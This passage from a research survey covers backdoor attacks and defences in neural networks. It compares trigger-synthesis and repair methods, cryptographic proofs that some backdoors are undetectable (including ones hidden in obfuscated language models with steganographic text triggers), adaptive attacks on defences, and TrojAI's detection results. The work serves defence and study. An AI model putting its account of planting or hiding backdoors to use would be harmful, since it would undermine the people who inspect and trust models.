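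The target label emerges only at the end, as the label the classifier most often gives to the generated images. Xu, Huang and colleagues trained ten CIFAR-10 models for each attack and ran every method five times on each. The table shows how often each method named the right label:

| Method | Ordinary patch | WaNet | Input-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 100% | 16% | 18% |
| Search without a mask (Tao and colleagues) | 100% | 16% | 16% |
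| FeatureRE | 82% | 18% | 22% |
| UNICORN | 100% | 86% | 18% |
| BTI-DBF | 100% | 100% | 100% |

BTI-DBF also identified the right label every time for models of traffic signs and of 100 ImageNet classes that had been backdoored with the input-aware attack. The method depends on separating the features first. When the researchers skipped that step and let the generator change all the features, the score on CIFAR-10 models with the same attack fell to 22%, compared with 10% for guessing.

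The choice of layer matters too:

| Layer where BTI-DBF cuts the network | Ordinary patch | WaNet | Input-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11th | 94% | 20% | 32% |
| 13th | 100% | 62% | 8% |
| 15th | 100% | 100% | 16% |
| 17th (last) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

When FeatureRE was tested with the network cut earlier, it lost the same amount of accuracy on both kinds of trigger. But here the patch is easy to find at every depth, while the input-aware trigger can be found only in the last layer. One would expect this if the network needs most of its layers to check whether a trigger fits its image. However, the evidence comes from only one method on one type of network, and an attack that reduces the number of colours in every image by a fixed rule also became hard to find in earlier layers.

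### Shaking the neurons

Identifying the target label of a model already known to have a backdoor is easier than deciding whether a model has one. Xu, Liu and colleagues, who developed BAN, tested how well BTI-DBF detects backdoors, using 20 models per attack. It flagged 19 of the models with input-aware backdoors, seven with WaNet, five with an ordinary patch and none with blended noise. It flagged no clean models.

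They trace the failures to the first step. In the three-neuron example, the mask (1, 1, 1) does as well as (1, 1, 0). It keeps everything needed for classification and leaves only zeros, which no network can use to label an input. Nothing in the objective discourages this mask, but it gives the generator no features to change.

A penalty on the size of the mask, λ·|m|, breaks the tie. With it, BTI-DBF flagged 18 of the 20 patch models, all 20 with blended noise and 18 of the WaNet models. But the penalty's effect on the mask differed greatly between attacks. In an input-aware model, the mask barely changed and still covered about 7,900 of the 8,192 features. The few features outside it were useless for labelling clean images, with a loss of 2.25 (a uniform guess over ten classes has a loss of 2.30). In a patch model, the mask shrank from 8,054 features to 2,259, and the features outside it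 labelled clean images almost as well as those inside.

Xu, Liu and colleagues criticise BTI-DBF, as they do FeatureRE and UNICORN, for relying on prominent backdoor features. An attack that varied its triggers without producing such prominent features could be harder to find.

BAN therefore starts with the network's weights. It multiplies each neuron's weights by 1 + δ and its bias by 1 + ξ, and searches for the values of δ and ξ, capped at 0.3 on CIFAR-10, that most increase the error on clean images. A clean model's errors are spread over many labels, while many of a backdoored model's errors go to the target label because the backdoor provides a shortcut to it.

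The noise gives different results between runs, so BAN combines it with the penalised feature mask. It runs clean images through the noisy network, keeps only the features outside the mask, and flags the model if the predictions concentrate on one label. BAN never produces a trigger. It needs 1% of the training data and took 56 seconds on a CIFAR-10 model, compared with 77 seconds for BTI-DBF in the same tests.

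The table shows how many of 60 models BAN and the penalised BTI-DBF flagged for each attack, across three types of network:

| CIFAR-10 models | BAN | BTI-DBF with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patch | 59 | 53 |
| Blended noise | 55 | 55 |
| WaNet | 59 | 48 |
| Input-aware | 59 | 54 |
| Fewer colour levels | 58 | 50 |
| Clean (false alarms) | 0 | 9 |

Xu, Liu and colleagues report that BAN improves detection by an average of 9.99 percentage points over their own improved version of BTI-DBF. The gain over the original BTI-DBF would be larger for patches and blended noise but small for the input-aware attack. On two larger datasets, BAN caught all 20 models backdoored with the input-aware attack and the original BTI-DBF caught 19, although BTI-DBF also flagged three of ten clean ImageNet models.

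The noise probably accounts for much of BAN's success on patch triggers, since BAN catches nearly all of them even though the mask fails to isolate the backdoor. The mask also depends heavily on the penalty's weight, λ. In one example, raising λ from 0.7 to 0.8 shrank the mask from 7,898 features to 597. BAN uses 0.75, but a defender would have to choose λ again for a new type of network.

### Repairing the model

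BTI-DBF's generator produces triggered images, so a defender can give them their correct labels and retrain the model on them. Xu, Huang and colleagues alternate between retraining the model and retraining the generator. This cut the input-aware attack's success rate from above 99% to 1.2% on CIFAR-10, 0% on traffic signs and 5.5% on ImageNet. WaNet's success rate fell to 3.4% or less on all three datasets. Benign accuracy dropped by two to four percentage points.

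That sounds like strong evidence that the generator had found the backdoor. But Xu, Liu and colleagues also tried retraining on clean images alone, with no triggers of any kind. Their table of success rates after repair makes the input-aware attack look rather fragile:

| CIFAR-10 attack | Before repair | Clean images only | BTI-DBF | BAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patch | 99.4% | 87.8% | 13.1% | 2.0% |
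| Blended noise | 100% | 100% | 100% | 4.1% |
| WaNet | 99.4% | 1.1% | 4.9% | 0.9% |
| Input-aware | 97.9% | 0.5% | 1.6% | 1.5% |

BAN's repair retrains the model to label clean images correctly both with and without the neuron noise. This helped a lot against patches and blended noise, but ordinary retraining worked about as well as any other method against the two attacks whose pixel changes vary with the image. A low attack success rate after repair is therefore weak evidence that a method has found a sample-specific trigger.

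In tests by Xu, Huang and colleagues, FeatureRE identified the correct target label in only 22% of runs of the input-aware attack on CIFAR-10, yet its repair cut the attack's success rate to 0.4%.

The fragility may depend on the network. In a Swin transformer, a newer type of image classifier, the input-aware attack still worked on 54.6% of images after clean retraining and 61.2% after BTI-DBF's repair. BAN's repair reduced the success rate to 9.8%. The backdoored transformer was only 76% accurate before any repair, so few customers would be likely to use it.

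### Cleaning the inputs

A defender who cannot change the model can clean its inputs instead. Xu, Huang and colleagues train a second generator to turn the first generator's triggered images back into the originals and to leave clean images largely unchanged. Every incoming image then passes through this second generator before reaching the classifier.

Against the input-aware attack, cleaning left a success rate of 3.7% on CIFAR-10, zero on traffic signs and 9.4% on ImageNet, and lowered benign accuracy by three to four points. When Februus, which removes and repaints the most influential region, was run on the same models, the attack still succeeded 32.4% of the time on CIFAR-10, and benign accuracy fell from 94% to 66%. Poor tuning may explain some of this, because in the same tests Februus also severely reduced accuracy on traffic signs with an ordinary patch. Still, the result is a direct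 test of Februus on a non-reusable trigger.

Chen, Shao and colleagues (2025) argue in *REFINE* that cleaning by trigger synthesis is inherently limited, because the cleaner is only as good as the synthesised trigger and the defender cannot check that trigger against the real one. If the search has instead found a natural weakness of the network, the cleaner learns to remove the wrong thing, and may damage ordinary features while leaving the real trigger in place.

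They add a theorem about cleaning in general. If F gives the model's output probabilities and T is the cleaner, then

average ‖F(x) − F(T(x))‖ ≤ 2α·√K·W

Here K is the number of labels, α is a constant that depends on the cleaner, and W is the Wasserstein distance between the features before and after cleaning (roughly, how far one set of features has to move to match the other). A cleaner that barely moves the features therefore can't change the predictions much. Chen, Shao and colleagues see this as a dilemma, because the cleaner should preserve the features of clean images but has to change the predictions for triggered ones.

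The theorem is too weak to support the conclusion. It applies separately to clean and triggered images, so it allows a cleaner to move the features of one group and not the other, as a cleaner trained on the right trigger would. The dilemma applies only to a cleaner that can't distinguish the two groups.

Their replacement, REFINE, builds on model reprogramming, which adapts a fixed model to a new task by changing its inputs and how its outputs are interpreted. REFINE first shuffles the output labels at random so that none keeps its original meaning. For example, the output "ship" might now mean "dog". REFINE then trains a U-Net to alter each image so that the model's output, interpreted with the shuffled labels, gives the original answer. The U-Net therefore has to turn a dog into something the model classifies as a ship. This requires changing nearly everything in the image, and the hope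 is that no trigger survives.

Chen, Shao and colleagues compared it with three synthesis methods, using each method's triggers to train a cleaner as BTI-DBF does. The table shows attack success rates after cleaning:

| Method | Patch, CIFAR-10 | Blended picture, CIFAR-10 | WaNet, CIFAR-10 | WaNet, ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 37.4% | 89.5% | 6.2% | 91.8% |
| UNICORN | 23.0% | 53.5% | 6.7% | 94.9% |
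| BTI-DBF | 5.6% | 61.5% | 4.4% | 92.2% |
| REFINE | 0.8% | 1.7% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

REFINE reduced benign accuracy by less than three points on CIFAR-10. The 92.2% figure for BTI-DBF is surprising because Xu, Huang and colleagues had reported 0.14% for the same attack on ImageNet. The two teams used different subsets, with 50 and 100 classes, but that hardly seems enough to explain the gap, so BTI-DBF's cleaning is evidently less reliable than its own paper suggests.

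REFINE's attack success rates may also overstate how well it works. If a trigger survived the redrawing, the model would answer "airplane", and the shuffled list would turn that into some other label, perhaps "frog". The attack would then count as a failure even though the image was still misclassified. Accuracy on the triggered images would show whether this happens, but the comparison includes only benign accuracy and attack success rate.

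REFINE also needs far more data than the others, although the images can be unlabelled. With a fifth of CIFAR-10, benign accuracy dropped from 92.3% to 83.9%.

### Starting from one image

A search on a single image normally ends at an adversarial perturbation, which exists in clean models too. Sun and Kolter (2023), in *Single Image Backdoor Inversion via Robust Smoothed Classifiers*, try to avoid this by changing the model before they search it. Their method, SmoothInv, makes many noisy copies of an image and averages the model's output probabilities over them:

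f̄(x) = (1/N)·Σ f(x + δᵢ)

Each δᵢ is a fresh sample of random noise, and N is 40. The noise tends to mask faint, speckled changes that fool the original model, so the smoothed model f̄ responds mainly to larger and more coherent features. SmoothInv searches for a change p, up to a fixed total size, that makes f̄ return the label c for x + p. In a backdoored model, the trigger should be one of the easiest such features to produce. An optional step removes the noise from each copy with a diffusion model, an image generator trained to do this.

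All the main tests used patches. The table shows how often the real trigger, and those rebuilt from a single image, changed the labels of other images:

| Trigger | Real trigger | SmoothInv | Same search without smoothing | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polygon, TrojAI model | 100% | 88.0% | 36.0% | 12.2% |
| 30×30 square | 54.0% | 88.2% | 54.0% | 16.0% |
| Nine pixels | 99.3% | 99.5% | 84.1% | 0% |
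| One pixel | 79.7% | 99.5% | 84.9% | 0% |

These figures somewhat overstate SmoothInv's performance, since Sun and Kolter gave it the target label and kept the best of eight settings for each starting image. But they did not disadvantage the search without smoothing in a way that would explain a gap of 52 points on the polygon. The rebuilt patterns also often appeared in the right place and colours.

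SmoothInv probably can't distinguish a non-reusable trigger from an ordinary adversarial perturbation. Every search has the same size limit, so the defender can't identify the target label by comparing trigger sizes. Sun and Kolter instead add each rebuilt pattern to other clean images and choose the label whose pattern also works on them. A non-reusable trigger fails this test, which also means the defender needs several images to choose the label, even though each search uses only one. Sun and Kolter say the method does not extend to warps, photo filters or faint adaptive triggers.

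Smoothing might still help by removing many adversarial perturbations while leaving some triggers intact. The input-aware attack survives heavy blurring, so its triggers may also survive the noise. A defender could then compare how easily single images reach each label in the smoothed model, without moving any pattern between images. These experiments didn't test this, and a fainter trigger such as LIRA's might vanish along with the perturbations.

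*Isolate Trigger* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also works image by image. It targets backdoors designed to evade synthesis, with triggers that are large, numerous or laid over the object itself. Such triggers make it more likely that a search for the trigger behind "airplane" will produce a picture of wings instead. The method therefore starts from the photograph's own label. It alters a photograph of a dog so that the model is less likely to label it "dog", without specifying which label should replace it. If the label changes from "dog" to "airplane" unusually quickly and often, that pair of labels is suspicious.

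To locate the trigger, Isolate Trigger perturbs different parts of the image and compares how strongly the suspect model and a clean model respond. Regions that affect both models probably belong to the object. The method searches only the regions where the two responses differ moderately.

On traffic signs with stripes across the whole image, it found 83% of the backdoored classes, compared with 10% for Neural Cleanse. On faces, it found 99% both for a coloured square laid over the features and for a backdoor triggered by a smile, compared with 95% and 72% for Neural Cleanse. The researchers present the smile as a version of the "horizontal" backdoor, but in the original attack, a feature such as rain only switched on a separate white square. After repair, no attack succeeded more than 2.6% of the time.

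The defender has to train that clean model on their own data, and if they can train a good one, they have less need of the suspect model. The method might reveal some sample-specific backdoors, since it counts the labels that images end up with and doesn't require the same change to every image. But it would work only if the backdoor made the target label unusually easy to reach from each image, which is doubtful for the input-aware attack because its patterns are conspicuous. None of the six attacks in the evaluation computes a trigger from the image.

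### Attackers who know the method

To attack BTI-DBF, Xu, Huang and colleagues retrained a patch-backdoored model so that the features outside the mask could also label clean images correctly. This should make the features inside and outside the mask impossible to separate, but repair still cut the attack's success rate to 0.8% and cleaning cut it to 5.3%. Repair also cut the success rate of the composite attack, whose trigger is a combination of ordinary features, to 1.9%. These results suggest that mixing the features is not enough to defeat every search inside the network.

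Xu, Liu and colleagues report that BAN withstood two existing attacks that bring triggered and clean features closer together, including SSDT, whose triggers vary with the image. Neither attack targets the neuron noise. An attacker with full control could train the classifier to stay accurate under such noise, much as BAN's repair does, while keeping the backdoor.

Sun and Kolter tried to defeat SmoothInv with a trigger made of a patch of random noise, but the trigger stopped working altogether once the diffusion model had cleaned the image. Without the diffusion model, SmoothInv rebuilt triggers that worked on 65% to 91% of images, depending on the size limit. They also trained a model to ignore its nine-pixel trigger in noisy images, but the trigger SmoothInv rebuilt still worked 88.8% of the time.

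Chen, Shao and colleagues gave the attacker full knowledge of REFINE except for the random order of the labels. The attacker trained the backdoored model against a simulated copy of the defence, but the attack success rate after cleaning stayed near 1%.

Of these attacks, only SSDT has triggers that depend on the image. None of the five evaluations includes ISSBA or LIRA. The table lists WaNet as sample-specific because its pixel changes vary from image to image, although its warp is the same for every image.

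| Method | What must be the same across images | Clean data | Sample-specific attacks tested | Result on those attacks | Attack aimed at the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BTI-DBF | Which features carry the backdoor | 5% of the training set | Input-aware, WaNet | Right target label in 88% to 100% of trials, depending on the network; cleaning WaNet failed in a later ImageNet test | Yes, with a fixed patch |
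| BAN | The label that noisy neurons favour | 1% to detect, 5% to repair | Input-aware, WaNet, SSDT | 59 of 60 models flagged for each of the first two | No, only existing attacks on feature separation |
| SmoothInv | The pattern, when tested on other images | One image to search, more to decide | None | – | Yes, two, with fixed patches |
| REFINE | Nothing about the trigger | A large unlabelled set | WaNet | Success rate of 1.0% to 1.4% | Yes, one |
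| Isolate Trigger | The label that images change to | Enough to train a clean model | None | – | Attacks designed to evade older scanners |

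## Triggers that no efficient search can find

A better search might find the triggers used in the attacks described so far. For another kind of backdoor, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that no efficient algorithm can find even one input that activates it, including an algorithm that can read the model's weights. The proof relies on a standard cryptographic assumption.

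### A trigger that works like a signature

A digital signature is a string of bits that shows who approved a message. The signer uses a secret key to compute a signature for any message, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. Without the secret key, nobody can produce a valid signature for a new message in a reasonable time, even after seeing signatures on many other messages of their choice. A signature copied from one message to another is invalid.

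In the backdoored model, a signature check runs alongside the original classifier. It treats most of the input as a message and a small part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the model returns whatever label the attacker wants, and otherwise it returns the original classifier's output. To have a photograph of a dog labelled "airplane", the attacker signs the photograph and hides the signature in it with small changes. The same signature is not valid for a photograph of a truck, because that photograph is a different message.

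This trigger is more extreme than any that a classifier has learned in experiments. Triggers from the input-aware attack occasionally work on another image, but a copied signature practically never does. BELT's triggers must be almost exact, while a signature with one wrong bit fails. (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues note that an error-correcting code could make the trigger tolerate some noise.)

Their theorem covers every training procedure and assumes only that one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and most of cryptography depends on them. The theorem has two conclusions:

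- **Black-box undetectability.** No efficient algorithm that can only query the model can distinguish it from the original. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the key length.
- **Non-replicability.** Seeing triggered inputs does not help anyone without the key to make new ones, even if they can request triggered versions of any images they like.

Non-replicability is stronger than non-reusability. The denoising attack's triggers almost never work when copied to another image, but anyone who worked out the method could make a new trigger by running another photograph through a similar network. Knowing the method is not enough to make a new trigger when the backdoor uses signatures. The formal definition compares an observer who has seen triggered inputs with one who has seen only the model, because both may be able to find ordinary adversarial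 perturbations.

### What the theorem rules out

The signature-backdoored model almost certainly returns the same label as the original classifier on every stamped image that Neural Cleanse tries, because a different label would require a forged signature. Any stamp that works must therefore exploit a weakness that the original classifier also has. The same limit applies to methods that start from a single image, use a generator or improve the optimisation, if they have to produce an input that activates the backdoor.

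Searching the network's internal features has the same problem if the feature values must come from real inputs. FeatureRE takes its values from altered images, so it would first need an image with a valid signature. ABS changes neuron activations directly and might detect a neuron that is active only when the signature is valid, but it could not then synthesise an image that activates this neuron.

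However, the theorem does not rule out a defender noticing the signature check. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues acknowledge that someone with the weights may be able to tell that the model has a backdoor, and Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) say in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* that such an inspection would easily find it. A defender who located the check could remove it, or use the model's public key to screen incoming images for signatures, although that key cannot create them. This part of the theorem also does not cover methods such as BAN, which never try to produce a trigger.

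Retraining may not remove a backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that an attacker can rewrite any neural network as one of similar size that computes the same function but that gradient descent cannot change, whatever the training objective. However, a customer who tried to adapt such a model to a new task would notice that training had no effect.

*Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) describes a working version for image classification. Checking the signatures takes a lot of computation, and the scheme is suitable only when outsiders can query the model but not inspect it.

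### Backdoors that the weights do not reveal

White-box undetectability means that no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored model from a clean one, even given all of the model's weights and training data. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) points out that this is strictly stronger than the black-box guarantee, because someone with the weights can also run any test that only needs queries.

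Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved this for models trained with random Fourier features, which are networks with one hidden layer whose random weights stay fixed during training. The attacker follows the training procedure and tampers only with the random numbers. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard. A similar result covers one-hidden-layer networks with random weights and ReLU units, the most common type of artificial neuron. It relies on the difficulty of sparse PCA, which means detecting slight extra variation along a few coordinates of random data.

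In both cases the trigger is universal, meaning the attacker adds the same secret pattern to every input. Anyone who sees an image with and without the pattern can subtract one from the other and reuse the result. Yet trigger synthesis can't reliably expose the backdoor, because a search that found such a pattern in backdoored models but not in clean ones would distinguish the two, which no efficient test can reliably do. A trigger therefore doesn't have to be sample-specific to evade efficient scanners.

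The secret pattern may give the attacker little advantage, though. The 2022 theorem shows only that the backdoor is hidden, and *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports that in the Fourier-feature model, someone without the key can efficiently compute stronger adversarial examples than the key provides.

### Larger networks and language models

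Later papers extend white-box undetectability to larger models, each with a different restriction. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the developer obfuscates every network before release, for example to protect trade secrets. It uses indistinguishability obfuscation, which rewrites programs so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent programs a rewritten version came from. If such obfuscation and one-way functions exist, any training procedure followed by obfuscation can conceal a backdoor that is white-box undetectable and non-replicable. The paper extends the idea to language models by using steganography to hide the trigger in text. The constructions are purely theoretical, and the guarantee assumes that the customer expects an obfuscated network.

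Other researchers have built cryptographic functions into the weights of a language model. According to Eggen and colleagues, no efficient algorithm can activate the resulting backdoor without the key, even with full access to the weights, but inspection might still show that the model has been altered.

Bogdanov and colleagues prove a result that holds even against a defender with unlimited computing power. It covers deep networks that meet three conditions:

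- The first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses n input values to m.
- The later layers neither stretch nor shrink distances too much.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a limited range.

Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, no test can beat guessing by more than about √(m/n), where the first layer compresses n values to m. If it compresses a million values to 100, that is about 1%. Unlike a backdoor that makes a model label a dog as an airplane, this one lets someone with the key change an input substantially while leaving the model's output almost the same. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the key can efficiently find such a pair of inputs. A defender with unlimited time could find one by trying every possibility, but this wouldn't show that the model has a backdoor, because clean models of this type contain such pairs too.

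In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) use the models most like the classifiers in earlier experiments. They plant a backdoor with one fixed trigger in pretrained image classifiers and prove that detecting it is at least as hard as sparse PCA. The attack succeeded more than 93% of the time on CIFAR-10. Across nine combinations of network and dataset, Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE and UNICORN distinguished backdoored models from clean ones with an average advantage of 0.12, where 0 is random guessing.

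The proof compares the backdoored model with a copy of the original that has random noise added to its weights. Eggen and colleagues object that ordinary training does not produce such noisy weights. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out that a defender could notice the noise, even if they couldn't tell whether it hid a backdoor. Eggen and colleagues propose their own attack on modern image networks. Neural Cleanse and SmoothInv failed to neutralise it, but the claim that it is undetectable is only a conjecture.

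The table lists the models and conditions that each theorem covers. The last column shows whether someone who sees an input before and after triggering can reuse the change on other inputs.

| Result | Models | What the defender can use | Assumption behind undetectability | Reusable trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, signatures | Any | Queries | One-way functions exist | No |
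| Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, random features | One hidden layer with random weights | Weights and training data | Lattice problems or sparse PCA are hard | Yes |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Networks obfuscated before release | Weights | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist | No |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer and two other restrictions | Weights and unlimited computation | None | Yes |
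| Choudhary and colleagues | Pretrained image classifiers, compared with noisy copies | Weights | Sparse PCA is hard | Yes |

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a defence that cleans every model without checking for a backdoor. The paper compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them.

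The starting point is an old method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 10, so that only the last digit counts, but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add 3 and 5, the user picks a random number, say 6. The program computes 3 + 6 = 9 and 5 − 6 = 9 (modulo 10), and then 9 + 9 = 8, which is the right answer. Each attempt uses the program three times, so it fails at most about 45% of the time, and a majority vote over many attempts with fresh random numbers is almost always correct, even if the user doesn't know which inputs the program gets wrong.

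The defender wants a classifier's answers to depend on what the model gets right on average, not on how it handles inputs the attacker picked. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues call a defence secure if its output is nearly the same as that of a clean model chosen independently of the suspect one. They prove that such a defence is possible in two settings, using only queries to the model and, for some versions, fresh labelled data.

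In the first, the defence produces an entire clean model. The inputs are uniformly random bit strings, and the true labels must be close to a "Fourier-heavy" function, a sum of simple patterns each with substantial weight. Shallow decision trees are an example. Any accurate model, backdoored or not, must contain all of these patterns, so the defence extracts them and re-estimates their weights from fresh data. The backdoor is not one of these patterns, so the new model does not contain it.

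In the second, the defence corrects one prediction at a time, and the true labels must be close to a linear or polynomial function of the inputs. For linear labels, it queries the model at two random points on a line through the input, extrapolates along the line to the input, repeats this several times and takes the median. The number of queries doesn't depend on n, the number of values in each input, whereas learning a linear function from scratch takes a number of examples proportional to n. The disadvantage is that errors grow, so in the basic version, a prediction accurate to within δ requires a model accurate to within δ/(20n) on most inputs. For 1,000 input values, the model must be 20,000 times as precise as the corrected prediction.

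The main difference from smoothing is that the random points can be far from the original input. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues had already proposed smoothing as a defence, but it works only if the noise is large compared with the trigger. An attacker who controls the model can make it answer wrongly everywhere near a chosen input, including on all the noisy copies.

These theorems make no assumption about how the attacker built the backdoor, so they also apply to signature-based backdoors. But they require the true labels to have a simple mathematical form, and whether a photograph shows a dog is not close to a linear function of its pixels. Nobody has shown how to work out the label of one photograph from a model's outputs on other random photographs. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that such methods could one day work on real models.

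### Recognising a triggered input

A defender who can't find a trigger may still be able to recognise one when it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a clean function f from a known class of functions.
2. Chance picks one input x* from that distribution as the trigger.
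3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must give a different answer from f on x*, but may differ on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, and has to say which.

The defender can read the whole function. The trigger x* has to be random, because an attacker who knew it in advance could start with a function that treats it as an exception and then remove the exception. The exception would then be in the "clean" function instead of the "backdoored" one, and the defender would have no way to tell which was which.

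With unlimited computation, the answer depends on the class's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way. The defender's best chance of winning is

max(½, 1 − Θ(VC·ε))

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". If the VC dimension is 1,000 and the backdoor changes one input in a million, the product is 0.001 and the defender nearly always wins. If it changes one in a thousand, the product is 1 and the defender may do no better than guessing.

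The defender wins by relearning the function from a batch of random inputs labelled by the suspect model. The batch is small enough that it probably misses the few inputs the attacker changed. The defender repeats this with new batches, takes a majority vote of the relearned functions on the suspicious input's label, and rejects the input if the suspect model gives it a different label.

That strategy can take exponential time. Christiano and colleagues therefore also ask what an efficient defender can do, and prove three things:

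- If an efficient algorithm can learn every function in a class from examples, an efficient defence exists for that class. The converse is false, at least in a standard theoretical model in which programs can consult a shared random function.
- For small decision trees with uniformly random inputs, defence takes no longer than running the tree once. The defender checks how deep in the tree the input ends up, because a branch that affects very few inputs has to be deep.
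- If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defence works for the class of all reasonably small circuits.

The last result is stronger than the signature theorem. A defender who reads the weights of a network with an ordinary signature check can recognise a triggered input but not create one, while obfuscation prevents them from doing either. Neural networks can simulate any such circuit, so no efficient method can protect every possible network. A network produced by ordinary training may still be much easier to defend than one an attacker designed to be unreadable. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether efficient defence is possible for shallow circuits, which no algorithm can learn efficiently if a common cryptographic assumption holds.

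### What poisoned data can install

An attacker has to write a signature check into a model, whereas the classifiers in earlier experiments learned their backdoors from examples. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that no efficient attacker can use poisoning to install a rule for separating triggered from clean inputs if that rule is too hard for any efficient algorithm to learn. The proof assumes that the rule enters training only through the labels of the poisoned examples. If training succeeds, it has learned the rule from those examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it equally well by running the same procedure.

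Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using sequences of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023 as inputs. Under an easy rule, a sequence was a trigger if the number at one secret position was at least 512. Under a hard rule, the attacker multiplied all 16 numbers by secret weights, added them up modulo 1,024, and checked whether the result was at least 512. Attacker and defender each trained on equally many examples, including 10,000 triggers:

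| Rule | Attacker's accuracy on new inputs | Defender's accuracy on new inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 86% to 94% | 85% to 93% |
| Hard | 50% to 51% | 48% to 51% |

With the hard rule, the attacker's models still classified 82% to 87% of their training examples correctly, so they had memorised examples without learning the rule. Both rules were secret, which shows that secrecy alone does not protect a backdoor.

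The theorem seems to cover ISSBA, whose encoder stays the same throughout. A defender with enough clean and ISSBA images should be able to train a detector about as reliable as the backdoor. The theorem fits the input-aware attack less well. It requires the training inputs to come from the same distribution as those in the eventual attack, but the input-aware attack's trigger generator keeps changing while the classifier trains.

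The theorem also assumes the defender has labelled examples of triggered inputs, which a customer scanning a newly downloaded model does not have. Kaneko treats obtaining them as a separate problem and notes that access to the weights does not solve it.

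## Trigger synthesis in the TrojAI programme and in language models

In most of the experiments so far, the testers had invented either the attack or the defence. In IARPA's TrojAI programme, which supplied the models for testing K-arm, one group of researchers planted the backdoors and other teams had to find them in models they had never seen. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes the methods and results.

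### How the rounds worked

The programme began in 2020 with image classifiers and later added language tasks, object detection, game-playing agents, malware detection and large language models. The testers trained 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. In each round, they published a training set of models labelled clean or backdoored. The teams used it to build detectors, which NIST ran on a hidden test set without network access. Each detector had to return the probability that a given model contained a backdoor.

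Teams could submit again about every 12 hours, which let them gradually tune a detector to the hidden models. NIST kept a third set of models to check for this.

The programme first ranked detectors by cross-entropy, the average over all models of

−ln p for a backdoored model, and −ln(1 − p) for a clean one

Lower cross-entropy is better, and a detector that always outputs 0.5 scores 0.69. The other score is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a detector assigns a higher backdoor probability to a random backdoored model than to a random clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

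Suppose a detector assigns backdoor probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 to two backdoored models, and 0.7 and 0.2 to two clean ones. It ranks three of the four backdoored-clean pairs correctly, so its AUC is 0.75, and its cross-entropy is 0.51. Halving all four probabilities would leave the AUC unchanged but worsen the cross-entropy to 0.63. Cross-entropy therefore depends on how well calibrated the probabilities are, and confident mistakes increase it sharply. In August 2020, one detector had an AUC of 0.71 but a cross-entropy of 6.19. Teams learned to avoid probabilities close to 0 or 1, and the programme eventually made AUC its main score.

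### Results by round

Reese and colleagues conclude that trigger synthesis achieved acceptable results in more than half of the rounds. They list scores for 17 rounds, out of 25 that tested detection. The table shows the team with the highest AUC in each:

| Task | Round | Team | AUC | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | June 2020 | Purdue | 0.91 | 0.30 |
| Image classification | August 2020 | Purdue | 0.91 | 0.34 |
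| Image classification | December 2020 | Purdue | 0.92 | 0.32 |
| Image classification | February 2021 | SRI | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Image classification | September 2022 | SRI | 0.86 | 0.48 |
| Sentiment of a text | March 2021 | Indiana | 0.95 | 0.31 |
| Sentiment of a text | April 2021 | Purdue | 0.94 | 0.26 |
| Finding names in a text | May 2021 | Purdue | 0.92 | 0.30 |
| Answering questions | September 2021 | Purdue | 0.92 | 0.31 |
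| Language summary round | January 2022 | Purdue | 0.92 | 0.33 |
| Object detection | August 2022 | Purdue | 0.96 | 0.17 |
| Object detection | February 2023 | Purdue | 0.93 | 0.28 |
| Agent in a grid world | July 2023 | SRI | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| Agent in a random grid world | August 2023 | SRI | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| Android malware | November 2023 | SRI | 0.99 | 0.29 |
| Malicious network traffic | February 2024 | SRI | 0.71 | 0.65 |
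| Large language models | April 2024 | SRI, Purdue | 1.00 | 0.28, 0.32 |

In February 2021, detectors from two of the three teams listed did well, with AUCs of 0.93 and 0.90, but the third team's detector had an AUC of only 0.61.

Not all of these detectors synthesised triggers. For the grid-world agents, SRI measured how small changes in what an agent observes affect its actions. In the language-model round, SRI looked for text that a model had memorised unusually well, and Purdue's method, BAIT, reconstructed the attacker's intended response. BAIT tries each token (a word or piece of a word) as the start of that response and checks whether the model continues with the same text whatever the prompt.

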